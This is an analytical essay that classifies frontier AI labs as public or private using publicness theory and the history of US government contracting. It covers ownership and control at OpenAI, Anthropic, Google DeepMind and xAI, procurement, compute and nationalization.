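# Publicness theory and the contract state as ways of classifying frontier AI labs

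## What "public" and "private" mean for an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American labs are private in the ordinary legal sense, because private shareholders own them or their parent companies. They also sell to government agencies, and several let officials test new models before release. Two bodies of scholarship deal with such organizations. Publicness theorists, who work mostly in public administration, hold that an organization is public to the degree that political authority influences it, whoever owns it. H. L. Nieburg gave the name "contract state" to a government that pursues its ends mainly through contracts with private firms. Writers on the contract state describe how a government can direct companies it does not own and come to depend on them.

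### The ownership test

People usually classify an organization as public if the state owns it and private if anyone else does. By this test, a city's waterworks is public, a bakery is private, and a corporation mostly owned by a government is a state-owned enterprise. Scholars of publicness call this the "core" approach.

Lawyers have good reasons to keep the distinction between public and private. A statute or share register usually shows which category an organization belongs to, and the category has legal consequences. An American can demand records from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, but not from the Pentagon's suppliers. The First Amendment limits what a government agency may do to a speaker, but mostly doesn't restrict private companies.

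The ownership test is misleading for a firm like Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter. Lockheed's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange and its shareholders collect the dividends, so the test classes it as private, like the bakery. But the US government has a large say in what the company makes. It supplies well over half of Lockheed's revenue, decides how many F-35s to order, and has to approve any sale of the aircraft to another country.

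Ownership can also be partial, which a yes-or-no test handles badly. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and that President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. A lab in which the government held a small minority stake would be neither state-owned nor entirely privately owned.

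### Public companies and public benefit corporations

The business terms "going public" and "public company" add to the confusion. A company goes public when it offers its shares to outside investors on a stock exchange, and it is then called a public company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic is still private by the ownership test, because a listing does not transfer the company to the state.

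A stock market listing brings the company under more state rules, because securities law requires it to report its finances. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the pressure for openness that comes with a listing could be as powerful as the safeguards in Anthropic's own corporate structure (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

The other term, "public benefit corporation" (PBC), means a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Gadinis illustrates the difference from an ordinary corporation with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that, on Gadinis's reading, its directors could not lawfully have refused merely because they distrusted him. The directors of a PBC could have considered factors besides price.

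But the state does not fund a PBC or choose its directors, and the company writes its own definition of the benefit. The experts Ortutay interviewed think this leaves Anthropic wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. A PBC is an unusual kind of private company. The glasses retailer Warby Parker is also one, and the form on its own is poor evidence of publicness.

### The legal form of the four labs

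Four labs dominate the American debate about state control: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In early December 2026 their legal forms were these.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, operates through OpenAI Group PBC, an unlisted public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.
- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and a trust chooses some of its directors.
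- Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, and Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed corporation of the conventional kind.
- xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is part of the listed rocket and satellite company SpaceX.

xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX listed its shares in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI had also planned to list, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the plan on hold in September, citing AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

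Google DeepMind and xAI are each owned by a much larger company, so it matters whether one is classifying the lab or its parent. NASA and the Pentagon pay SpaceX, xAI's parent, to launch spacecraft, and those payments would count toward SpaceX's publicness even if xAI never sold the government anything.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, ownership and control are already separate, with no state involved. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Yet the foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group and can replace any director at any time. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep control of the board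 even if it sold its entire stake. It was still in control in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees, holds a single share that has voting rights but no claim on profits. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect three more, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but a board committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. In April 2026, the business scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg described both OpenAI and Anthropic as under nonprofit control in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*. That still looks right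 for OpenAI. Anthropic's later share prospectus supports a weaker claim, that the trust can block many decisions but may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

If a private foundation can control a company without owning most of it, a public authority might be able to do some of the same. California's attorney general has already done a little of this with OpenAI, without the state buying any shares. Because OpenAI began as a charity, it had to satisfy the state's charity regulator before it could restructure. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation and "extensive negotiations" with the company. Bonta's office won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. Eldar and Ørberg's Bloomberg Government article adds that a memorandum of understanding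 gives the attorney general continuing oversight.

### Contracts, research centers, compute, clearances and nationalization

Under a procurement contract, a government agency buys goods or services for its own use. An AI lab might sell an agency access to an existing model, or the work of adapting one. The contract brings the lab money and sets terms for what the product must do, who may use it, and for what purposes. Either side can refuse to sign, but the company's practical freedom to refuse depends on how badly it needs the sale and on what else the government can do to it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 began as a disagreement about contract terms of this kind.

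A federally funded research and development center goes much further. A government agency pays for a long-term research organization, and a university, nonprofit or company runs it under contract. The federal government funds NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, while the California Institute of Technology manages it and employs its staff. Such a center gets access to government information that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts. None of the four labs is such a center, but the form shows how close an organization can come to the state in funding and control while someone else employs its staff.

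Compute is the processing power a lab needs to train and run its models, which in practice means specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them. A lab cannot stay at the frontier without compute, so whoever can supply or withhold it has power over the lab. At present, that is mostly other companies. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven firms: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All seven make chips, design them or rent out computing power, and one owns a rival lab. Governments also influence access to compute through export rules, building permits and the power supply. The Cairo Review article even suggests that cloud providers, the companies that rent out data centers, may end up as "quasi-regulators" standing between the labs and the state.

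A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before it can hold or work with such information. A lab that wants classified work must accept the government's judgment about which of its people can do it, and the government can withdraw its approval, even though clearances involve no transfer of money or shares.

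Finally, nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets from private owners to the state, with or without compensation. It is the only event on this list that would change a lab's status under the ownership test. The Cairo Review article treats outright seizure as the far end of a range and argues that governments can do a great deal short of it, such as licensing compute or requiring priority access for the state. A gradual increase in state control over private AI labs without a transfer of ownership is commonly called "soft nationalization". The name is slightly unfortunate, since a transfer of ownership is what defines nationalization.

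### The question, and what could answer it

Lockheed shows that a company can move toward the state on funding and political control while its ownership stays private. It is less clear that AI labs will follow the same path. A weapons maker has few customers other than governments, whereas Anthropic's listing and the accompanying private sale raised about $119.5 billion from investors, a little of which went to existing shareholders who were selling. A company that can raise such sums privately does not need the Treasury as much as Lockheed does. It could remain privately funded and still come under close political control, an outcome that a single word like "nationalized" would describe badly.

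Classifying a lab has to start with conceptual analysis, because a count of contracts means little until someone has said what it is supposed to measure. Conceptual analysis can separate ideas that ordinary speech conflates, but it cannot place a particular lab on a scale. Company records are the most exact source for that. Share registers, prospectuses and contract databases give names and amounts, so they are most useful on ownership and funding. They are less useful on control, and their coverage varies between labs. An unlisted company like OpenAI has to publish less than a listed one, and classified contracts may not appear in open databases.

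Legal texts supply some of the missing information about control. A statute shows what the government may order a company to do, but an actual dispute is better evidence of whether an official would dare to give the order and whether a court would uphold it. When a lab and an agency want incompatible things, outsiders can see which one gives way. There have been few such disputes, though, and the parties contest the facts. According to the Cairo Review article, much of the detail about the government's temporary restriction on Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026 remained classified or in dispute afterward.

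History offers more cases, and historians can follow a contractor and its government customer over decades to see which came to depend on the other. Nobody can yet do this for an AI lab. But most of the older contractors had nothing like the labs' consumer business, which weakens the comparison. Surveys have a similar limit, because the organizations they sampled were not frontier AI labs. Researchers have measured government funding and political constraint across many laboratories and firms, then tested whether the more public ones behave differently. This guards against arguing from one vivid case, but it yields only averages and correlations.

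Forecasts are the weakest evidence, but they are the only evidence that directly addresses what the labs could become. The Cairo Review article predicts that the US government will increase its control over the labs in stages and leave their ownership unchanged unless there is a crisis. This is one analyst's reading of a few months of events. It is useful mainly because it lists the steps in advance, from mandatory reporting to classified development work, so readers can check which ones the government has already taken.

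## The theory: ownership, funding and political control as separate scales

Classifying organizations by ownership alone puts Lockheed Martin in the same class as a bakery, because the government owns neither. Since the 1950s, scholars of organizations have proposed several alternatives, starting with a single scale from public to private and later using separate scales for ownership, funding and political control.

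### From one line to two questions

In *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom compared the ways a society can control its organizations. Customers control a bakery through the market, because they can buy their bread elsewhere, while voters and officials control a tax office through politics. Dahl and Lindblom used the word "polyarchy" for a political system in which ordinary citizens have a good deal of control over their leaders. Scholars of publicness now use it more loosely to mean control through political processes and public officials rather than through markets.

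The two kinds of control ought to produce different behavior. As Rainey explains in *Understanding and Managing Public Organizations* (2009), Dahl and Lindblom expected an "enterprise", which depends on sales for its income, to watch its costs closely. The legislature gives an "agency" its tasks and sets its budget in a separate decision, usually based on past levels. If the agency finds a cheaper way to work, the legislature may cut its budget. Because aims like public safety are hard to measure, officials tend to control an agency by making it follow rigid procedures.

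Rainey considers this comparison oversimplified. He finds it more useful to treat agencies and enterprises as the ends of a continuum, with many kinds of organization in between. In his updated version, a company that answers only to general laws, such as workplace safety rules, is near the private end. It is followed, in order, by companies that do some government business, heavily regulated firms like electric utilities, companies that get most of their revenue from government contracts, and nonprofits funded entirely by government contracts and grants.

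Placing organizations on a single scale of publicness means ranking the utility against the contractor. But the state influences the utility through rules and the contractor through money, and there is no obvious reason the contractor should always count as more public.

In 1973, Gary Wamsley and Mayer Zald classified organizations by who owns them and who funds them, which gives four combinations. The government both owns and funds the Defense Department. It also owns the Postal Service, but customers fund that by buying stamps. A supermarket chain has private owners and private customers. Many defense contractors are privately owned but publicly funded, as is the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute that has done much of its work for the military.

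In Rainey's version of the scheme, General Motors counts as privately funded despite its large government contracts, because most of its revenue comes from private customers and because it could stop dealing with the government if it chose to. The second reason is separate from who pays. A company might get only a small share of its revenue from the state and still be unable to stop dealing with it, for instance because officials can also block its exports. Rainey notes that the scheme leaves out regulation altogether.

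### Perry and Rainey's eight types

In 1988, James Perry and Rainey added whether the market or the political system controls an organization to the questions of who owns it and who funds it. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which makes eight types. An organization that stays privately owned can be any of the first four types in the table.

| Type | Ownership | Funding | Control | Example |
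|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private enterprise | Private | Private | Market | IBM |
| Government contractor | Private | Public | Market | Grumman, now part of Northrop Grumman |
| Regulated enterprise | Private | Private | Polyarchy | Private electric utilities |
| Government-sponsored enterprise | Private | Public | Polyarchy | Corporation for Public Broadcasting |
| Bureau | Public | Public | Polyarchy | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
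| Government corporation | Public | Private | Polyarchy | Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation |
| State-owned enterprise | Public | Private | Market | Airbus |
| Government enterprise | Public | Public | Market | A government printing office that must sell its services to agencies |

The names and examples come from Rainey's textbook, and some of the examples are out of date. France, Germany and Spain now hold only about a quarter of Airbus between them, so the question of whether it is government-owned no longer has a clear yes-or-no answer.

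Zolin and Kropp (2008), in *Public or Private by Genetics or Design*, reprint the typology with a few differences. They call the last type "governmental enterprise" and know of no examples. Their example of a government-sponsored enterprise is the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which makes it unclear what counts as public funding. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a private nonprofit that passed federal money to radio and television stations. It depended on that money so heavily that it began closing down after Congress withdrew the funding in 2025. Fannie Mae, by contrast, earned its income in the mortgage business. The government supported it mainly through an unwritten promise to stand behind its debts, which let it borrow cheaply. Fannie Mae belongs in this type only if such a promise is a kind of funding. The same question arises about any company that the state helps with loans,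 guarantees or cheap land instead of contracts.

Control is even harder to define. Zolin and Kropp take public control to mean that the government makes the main decisions, both day to day and in the longer term. They also suggest a test, which is whether the government would rescue the organization or let its survival depend on its performance in the market. British air traffic control passes this test. A private company provides the service and users can be charged for it, but the government keeps the right to control it and has helped the company avoid bankruptcy. The definition and the test can give different answers, though. No official runs a private electric utility day to day, yet the table puts utilities under polyarchy. In 2008, governments rescued banks even though they had never made those banks' daily decisions.

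Zolin and Kropp's main example is a digital library on homeland security, which the US Naval Postgraduate School began building for its own students in 2003. Two years later the Department of Homeland Security wanted to open it to about 180,000 people. The library's managers asked whether some of the funding should be private, but assumed that the government would own and control the library. In Perry and Rainey's terms, they were choosing between a bureau and a government corporation. Zolin and Kropp thought a private owner could have run the library under government control, with some users paying and the state paying for others, but the managers kept it fully public.

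The case shows that ownership, funding and control can be separate choices. It also exposes a weakness in the typology, because an organization with mixed public and private funding does not fit any of the eight types exactly. Zolin and Kropp themselves think eight categories are too few.

### Bozeman's grid

In *All Organizations Are Public* (1987), Barry Bozeman had already proposed a different solution, replacing the yes-or-no questions with two continuous scales, political authority and economic authority.

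Political authority is power that government grants or limits, and it can constrain an organization or enable it. A license condition constrains its holder, while a law that lets a city's police make arrests enables them to do what private citizens mostly may not. Bozeman wrote that publicness can be a "shelter" or a "shackle" (quoted in Welch, 2014, *Public Finance and Outcomes in Higher Education*). Anderson (2013), in *The End of Publicness?*, describes Bozeman's model as a chain in which citizens hold primary authority, public officials hold secondary authority derived from the citizens, and an organization has whatever authority the officials pass on to it. Most private firms have little of this authority. They act on their own behalf and survive only as long as people choose to buy from them, whereas taxpayers must support the police.

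Economic authority is the control that an organization and its owners have over its capital, revenue and surplus. It can be estimated by asking whether the organization can raise money from investors, how much it may borrow, what happens to any surplus at the end of the year, and whether the owners can sell their stakes. Citizens, for example, cannot sell a share of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Economists who study property rights have long argued that people look after an asset differently when they can profit from it and sell it.

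Bozeman plotted political authority on the horizontal axis and economic authority on the vertical one. An owner-managed private firm is at the top left, with a lot of economic authority and very little political authority. A tax-funded government agency is at the bottom right. The space between these extremes includes corporations listed on a stock exchange, corporations that rely heavily on government contracts, government-sponsored enterprises, and government bodies funded by user fees.

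The second axis is needed because the two kinds of authority can rise together. If every organization fell on the diagonal between those two corners, Dahl and Lindblom's single line would be enough. The Nasdaq stock exchange, for example, has both kinds. Its parent has plenty of economic authority because it is a shareholder-owned company that sets its own business strategy and keeps its profits. Federal law also gives the exchange the job of policing the brokers who trade on it, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews changes to its rules. Nasdaq therefore has political authority in both senses. It can punish other firms, and officials limit how it does so.

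Anderson adds that political authority may control some of an organization's activities and economic authority others. Nasdaq's parent sells software to other exchanges like any technology company, but it submits its rules for brokers to the regulator. An average over the whole company would hide this difference. For the same reason, an organization's positions on political and economic authority are better reported separately than combined into a single publicness score. Nobody has shown how much extra political authority should offset a given amount of economic authority.

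### Where the two versions disagree

According to Anderson, researchers sort this literature into three approaches. The generic approach holds that management is much the same everywhere and that the public-private distinction matters little. The core approach, which usually relies on the ownership test, treats public and private organizations as fundamentally different. The dimensional approach places organizations along scales. Perry and Rainey's typology falls between the core and dimensional approaches, since it uses more than one dimension but still assigns every organization to a category.

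Cutting each scale of Bozeman's grid in half doesn't produce the eight types, mainly because his scales measure different things from the dimensions behind those types. Two scales cut in half also make only four boxes.

Ownership has no scale of its own in Bozeman's theory and affects an organization's position only through the control that the owner actually uses. The Norwegian state, for example, owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor, which sells its oil and gas at market prices and has shares listed in Oslo and New York. Perry and Rainey would class Equinor as a state-owned enterprise. Bozeman's grid would place it fairly close to a listed private oil company, as long as the Norwegian government behaves like an ordinary investor. If a minister started choosing where Equinor drilled, its position on the grid would change at once, but Perry and Rainey would still class it as the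 same type, at least until the interference became so great that polyarchy replaced the market.

The typology also treats market control and political control as alternatives, so Nasdaq, which is subject to both, does not fit well. Anyone classifying it would have to decide whether the market or the regulator matters more and leave out the other, whereas the grid can record both.

The eight types and the grid also treat change over time differently. When General Motors was failing in 2009, the White House pushed out its chief executive in March, while the government was still only a lender. The Treasury became the majority owner that summer and sold its last shares in 2013. In the eight types, GM changes type when the shares change hands. On the grid, it starts to move earlier, when officials begin to make decisions that used to belong to the board. The grid seems to measure the more important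 event here, although the typology has the advantage that anyone can check it against a share register.

Some evidence suggests that funding and political control vary separately. Welch used surveys on who sets tuition at American public universities and who decides how to spend it, and compared the results with the universities' public funding. If funding and control went together, the universities with the most public money should have had the least freedom over tuition. The correlations were weak, all below 0.25. In 2010, universities with more control over tuition did get a smaller share of their revenue from public sources, but this pattern did not hold when Welch followed about 150 universities across three years between 2002 and 2010. The universities were all legally public, and a company's relations with the state may work differently. Still, Welch's warning against using funding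 as a stand-in for political control seems sound.

### Four organizations in both versions

A government bureau such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US unemployment figures, is easy to classify. Congress votes the bureau's budget and can change its duties by law. The bureau is public on all three of Perry and Rainey's questions. It is near the bottom right corner of the grid because it cannot issue shares or build up profits to spend as it likes.

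Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21 bomber, is a government contractor in the eight types. It has private owners, gets most of its money from the state and, according to the typology, is under market control. The market control label is doubtful. The US government is the only buyer for the B-21, which gives it power over the company that ordinary customers lack. It also makes the law, and its officials decide which weapons they want, who may work on secret projects and which foreign governments may buy the results. Northrop Grumman is therefore well to the right of an ordinary manufacturer on the grid. It is also somewhat lower, since government auditors check the costs it charges on many contracts. But it can still raise capital, buy other companies and pay dividends, none of which the Bureau of Labor Statistics can do.

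A private electric utility may get no government money, yet a state commission typically decides what it can charge and so largely decides what its shareholders can earn. The utility usually has to serve everyone in its area, and in return it often gets an exclusive territory and a legal power to take land for its lines. Perry and Rainey call this a regulated enterprise. It is far to the right on the publicness grid, quite possibly farther than Northrop Grumman, and its economic authority is also limited because the commission's pricing decisions directly affect its revenue. Measuring state influence by government funding alone would miss nearly all of this.

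A federally funded research and development center like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory is the hardest of the four to classify, because NASA owns the site but the California Institute of Technology manages it. Specialists classify the ownership of such centers differently. Rainey's version of Wamsley and Zald's scheme lists Oak Ridge, another of these centers, as privately owned, which fits the organization that manages it. *The Emerging Federal Quasi Government* describes the similar laboratory at Los Alamos as government-owned and contractor-operated, which fits the buildings.

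The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's category depends on whether one classifies its manager or the facility itself. Classified by its manager, the laboratory is a government contractor if its agreement with NASA counts as a market transaction, and a government-sponsored enterprise if NASA's supervision counts as political control. The second label looks more accurate, given the ban on competing for ordinary federal contracts, but it groups a space laboratory with Fannie Mae. Classified as a facility, the laboratory looks like a bureau with hired staff. The grid avoids this choice. NASA decides most of what the laboratory does and controls nearly all of its money, so the grid places it near the Bureau of Labor Statistics regardless of who employs the engineers.

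In these four cases, the versions agree about the bureau and mostly agree about the utility. They differ on the contractor, where the typology has to classify a government's purchasing power as "the market", and on the research center, where the typology depends on ownership but the facts don't settle it.

### If every organization is public

All firms have to obey some laws, so if regulation makes a firm public, then every firm is public and the word no longer seems useful for classifying them.

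Bozeman accepted the first part of this argument. Anderson quotes him as saying that "some organizations are governmental, but all organizations are public." Nutt and Backoff (1993), in *Organizational Publicness and Its Implications for Strategic Management*, call this claim "perhaps a bit extreme", though they think it usefully draws attention to constraints and powers that managers overlook.

Bozeman's reply to the rest of the argument is that publicness is a matter of degree. Comparing organizations by their publicness is therefore useful even if all of them are public to some extent. Lockheed, for example, is far more public than a bakery.

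This reply works well against the objection as stated. General laws do little to weaken it because they apply to nearly everyone. A workplace safety rule that covers both the bakery and Lockheed raises both scores and leaves the gap between them about the same. Authority separates organizations when officials direct it at one firm or a small group of firms, as with a price order for a single utility or a ban on selling one aircraft abroad.

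But the theory is weaker at comparing degrees of publicness. Anderson reports that researchers generally agree on which kinds of change make an organization more public, but have found it difficult to measure how much. For example, a health inspector can close a bakery tomorrow, while the Pentagon has no such simple way to close Lockheed. The inspector's power is more drastic, but it covers only hygiene, while the Pentagon influences what Lockheed designs, whom it hires for secret work and where it sells. There is no common unit for adding up these different kinds of control.

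Many firms can be ranked without such a unit. If the state has more say over one firm than another on every important decision, the first firm is more public, however the decisions are weighted. The state has more say over Lockheed's product design, sales and staffing than over the bakery's, and less say only over hygiene, which few people would consider decisive. Northrop Grumman and the electric utility are harder to rank, because the state has more say over the utility's prices but more say over Northrop Grumman's products. They are best described as public in different ways, and any overall ranking depends on which decisions one cares about.

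Courts sometimes need a threshold for publicness, because a law such as the Freedom of Information Act either covers an organization or does not. Rainey suggests a reasonable compromise. He treats organizations that government owns and funds as clearly public, and privately owned firms with mostly private resources and no extensive regulation as clearly private. Questions of degree then arise mainly for the many organizations in between.

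Anderson's more damaging complaint is that publicness does not explain much even if it can be measured. He relies heavily on Andrews, Boyne and Walker, who concluded in *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance* (2011) that publicness makes little difference to how well organizations perform. Anderson thinks that, after sixty years of research, scholars should stop studying publicness and concentrate on management. That might be good advice for someone who wants to run a better hospital, but it is less persuasive for someone who wants to know who is in charge of it. Two hospitals could have identical death rates and waiting times even though a minister can close wards in the first and only a private board can do so in the second. Patients and voters would have good reason to care about that difference, but a study of performance would not detect it.

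### Public control and public outcomes

In *Putting Together the Publicness Puzzle* (2009), Stephanie Moulton, a scholar of public management, draws another conclusion from the disappointing results. Publicness may have little to do with whether an organization produces good outcomes for the public, or researchers may have measured it too narrowly. Moulton prefers the second explanation. She proposes that researchers ask what makes an organization more likely to provide public outcomes, rather than what makes it public. Her term "realized publicness" refers to public outcomes that are partly due to institutions embodying public values.

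Moulton distinguishes three kinds of institution and applies them to mortgage lenders. Regulative institutions are rules backed by penalties, such as the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law that presses banks to serve poorer neighborhoods. Associative institutions work through an organization's ties to others, such as a bank's partnership with a housing charity. Cultural-cognitive institutions are shared assumptions, for instance about what a responsible lender does. All three can affect who gets a mortgage and whether the borrower can repay it. A researcher who looked only at the Act might credit it with something the charity had achieved, or blame it for a failure that began with the lenders' assumptions.

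In *Integrative Publicness*, Bozeman and Moulton (2011) try to combine two lines of work. "Empirical publicness" tries to explain organizations by their mix of political and economic authority, while "normative publicness" tries to identify public values and get organizations to act on them. They admit that scholars had good reason to keep the two apart, because a theory of how organizations behave cannot by itself establish how they ought to behave. Their integrated framework is meant to help managers think about strategy, and they illustrate it with government policies that use technology to promote economic growth. It does not provide a formula for how much public benefit a given amount of state control will produce.

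Such a formula would need an agreed list of public values, and there isn't one. Bozeman's definition of public values, which Rainey quotes from a 2007 book, refers to a society's consensus about citizens' rights, their obligations, and the principles on which governments should act. Bozeman and Torben Jørgensen searched the scholarly literature for public values and found seven groups of them. Some of these values can conflict, such as openness and security. Bozeman thinks people can recognize clear failures without full agreement, as when poor people have to sell their organs to survive.

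A frontier AI lab can become more public without becoming better for the public, though the two are easily confused. In Bozeman's chain of authority, citizens influence an organization mostly through officials, who may want something that the citizens do not. A government could order a lab to build a system for tracking journalists. The lab would move to the right on the grid, because political authority would determine more of what it did, but most citizens would be worse off. Political control could also leave citizens worse off when officials mean well. An agency might reserve a lab's best model for its own work and leave hospitals with an inferior one, or spend years directing the lab toward a project that fails.

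Secrecy complicates the classification further because, as Rainey points out, "public" can refer to whose interests are at stake, who has access, or whether an organization acts for the community as a whole. A military base acts for the whole nation but is closed to most of its citizens. A lab that took on classified work would similarly become more public by acting for the state while becoming less open, and citizens would have less information with which to judge whether the work benefited them. A lab that kept its distance from the government might still publish a safety method that every other developer could use, producing a public benefit with very little political authority behind it.

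## Historical and case studies: the contract state and government by proxy

Publicness theorists ask how much influence the state has on an organization. Other scholars studied what happened when the US government gave much of its work to private organizations after the Second World War. They looked at missile builders, nuclear weapons plants, waste cleanup firms and mental health agencies, and found that a contractor can also gain influence over the government that pays it.

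### Price's "federalism by contract"

Before the Second World War, federal agencies spent little on research and seldom hired outsiders to do it. During the war, the federal government paid universities and companies to develop radar and the atomic bomb, and it kept paying them for similar work after 1945. In *Government and Science* (1954), the political scientist Don K. Price called this arrangement "federalism by contract", comparing the contractors to the American states. The federal government had long helped pay for projects that the states carried out, such as building highways, and it was now paying for weapons research in laboratories run by companies and universities.

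The RAND Corporation, which analyzed strategy for the Air Force, came out of this system. Smith (1967) explains in *The future of the not-for-profit corporations* why the government wanted such organizations. It urgently needed people to evaluate weapons and plan strategy, but had nobody suitable on staff and struggled to recruit them under civil service rules. It was also wary of using an ordinary company, because a firm that evaluated missile designs might also want to build the missile. A nonprofit corporation with private trustees, working under government contract, avoided both problems.

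Price returned to the subject in *The Scientific Estate* (1965). In *Who's Doing Work for Government?* (2002), the lawyer Dan Guttman quotes the book's best-known claim, that the fusion of economic and political power had brought a "diffusion of sovereignty". Price meant that government and business had become entangled, but public authority had spread outward from Washington instead of collecting there. The government could therefore take on far more work without becoming a vast bureaucracy.

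Price mostly approved of this, with one large reservation. In *The Scientific Estate*, he feared that agencies and congressional committees with a shared interest in some technology would gain power "without adequate responsibility", more than he feared that the president or Congress would become too powerful. For instance, an Air Force office might want a new bomber, and the committee that funds the bomber might include members whose districts have the factories that would build it. Neither the office nor the committee has much reason to ask whether the country needs the aircraft.

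### The Bell Report

In July 1961 President Kennedy asked David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, to review the government's research contracts. Bell's staff collected questionnaires from ten agencies and 71 laboratories, universities and contractors, and interviewed people at 28 sites. Their findings appeared in the bureau's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report. Federal spending on research and development had been about $100 million a year before World War II, and Bell's group expected it to reach $12.4 billion in fiscal 1963. Organizations outside the government did about 80 percent of the work.

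Some of these organizations had almost no customers besides the government. In 1958 the military accounted for 5 percent of General Motors' sales and 99.2 percent of those of the Martin Company, which built aircraft and missiles. Bell's group asked in what sense a firm like Martin was engaged in "free enterprise", and whether a corporation that existed to serve the government and was funded entirely by it was public or private. Publicness theorists later built a field on such questions, but Bell's group set them aside as philosophical. It declared that mixing public and private was good for the country and turned to how to manage it.

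The group's main rule was that officials answerable to the president and Congress must decide what research to pay for, who should do it and at what cost. They must also be able to supervise the work and judge the results. In some cases, particularly at the Defense Department, the government had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees do this. An official's signature was not enough, because an official who cannot follow a technical argument has to accept the adviser's conclusion, and the advice then becomes "de facto technical decisionmaking".

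The Bureau of the Budget also explained why the government had too few people who could follow the argument. Contractors offered scientists better pay and facilities, and often got the more interesting projects, while government laboratories kept the routine work. Government laboratory staff also had to spend time evaluating contractors and training some of them. A contractor's scientist could often advise senior officials directly, while a government scientist had to go through layers of supervisors. Many officials who ran large programs earned much less than outsiders working on small parts of the same programs. The group judged that, for at least ten years, the government had failed to attract or keep its share of new PhDs in mathematics and physics, experienced missile engineers and laboratory directors.

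The Bell Report pointed out that each decision to hire a contractor could be "wholly justified" on its own, but together the decisions unintentionally eroded the government's ability to manage its research.

The report is good evidence that officials were worried. Its signatories included the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, the three largest buyers of contract research. They wanted to keep buying it, so they had little reason to exaggerate its dangers, except that they were also asking Congress for higher federal salaries. Kennedy (1962) emphasized salaries in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, which accompanied the report. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, separately studied government laboratories that year and agreed with most of Bell's conclusions. But questionnaires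 and interviews cannot show how many scientists would have left for private industry even without the contracts.

### Nieburg's contract state

H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, drew a much harsher conclusion from the Bell Report's findings. In *The Contract State*, published in Dissent, he argued that the government contract had become a means of managing society, with effects comparable to those of taxes, tariffs and direct regulation. Contracts determine where engineers work, which regions grow and which companies survive. Nieburg thought political leaders missed this because they saw each contract as a separate purchase.

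Nieburg developed the argument in *In the Name of Science* (1966). According to Kirkus Reviews (1966), the book's thesis is that contracting had transferred a "quasi-public authority" to private centers of power. Research contracts subsidized companies in the arms and space races. They also amounted to disguised economic planning, and the companies that benefited included some of the loudest opponents of planning.

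Price and Nieburg agreed on most of the facts, and both compared contracting to federalism, but they disagreed about whether it was safe to spread public authority among private organizations. Price thought this kept power from concentrating, while Nieburg thought it put power beyond voters' control. The comparison with the states supports Nieburg's view. A governor who wastes federal highway money has to face the state's voters, but the directors of the Martin Company answered to shareholders, who had no reason to object if the government overpaid.

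Nieburg also wanted the government to keep its own laboratories and arsenals as a yardstick. An agency that builds some rockets itself has a rough idea of what a rocket should cost and how long it should take to build. If it buys every rocket, it can only compare a contractor with other contractors or with that contractor's own estimate.

The book got a mixed reception. Representative Henry Reuss, who chaired a House subcommittee on research, said its charges deserved serious consideration. Joel Franklin, in a review also called *In The Name of Science*, dismissed it as a "reckless diatribe". Franklin was hardly a neutral judge, because he taught applied science at Caltech, which ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA and relied on federal money for well over half of its research budget.

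A better objection is that dependence also made the contractors vulnerable. In 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, canceled Boeing's Dyna-Soar spaceplane after years of work, and Boeing could not stop him. A company that sells 99 percent of its output to the military is in an even weaker position when the military loses interest. The amount of money contractors received therefore does not prove Nieburg's case, which depends on who made the decisions.

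### Third-party government and the "hollow state"

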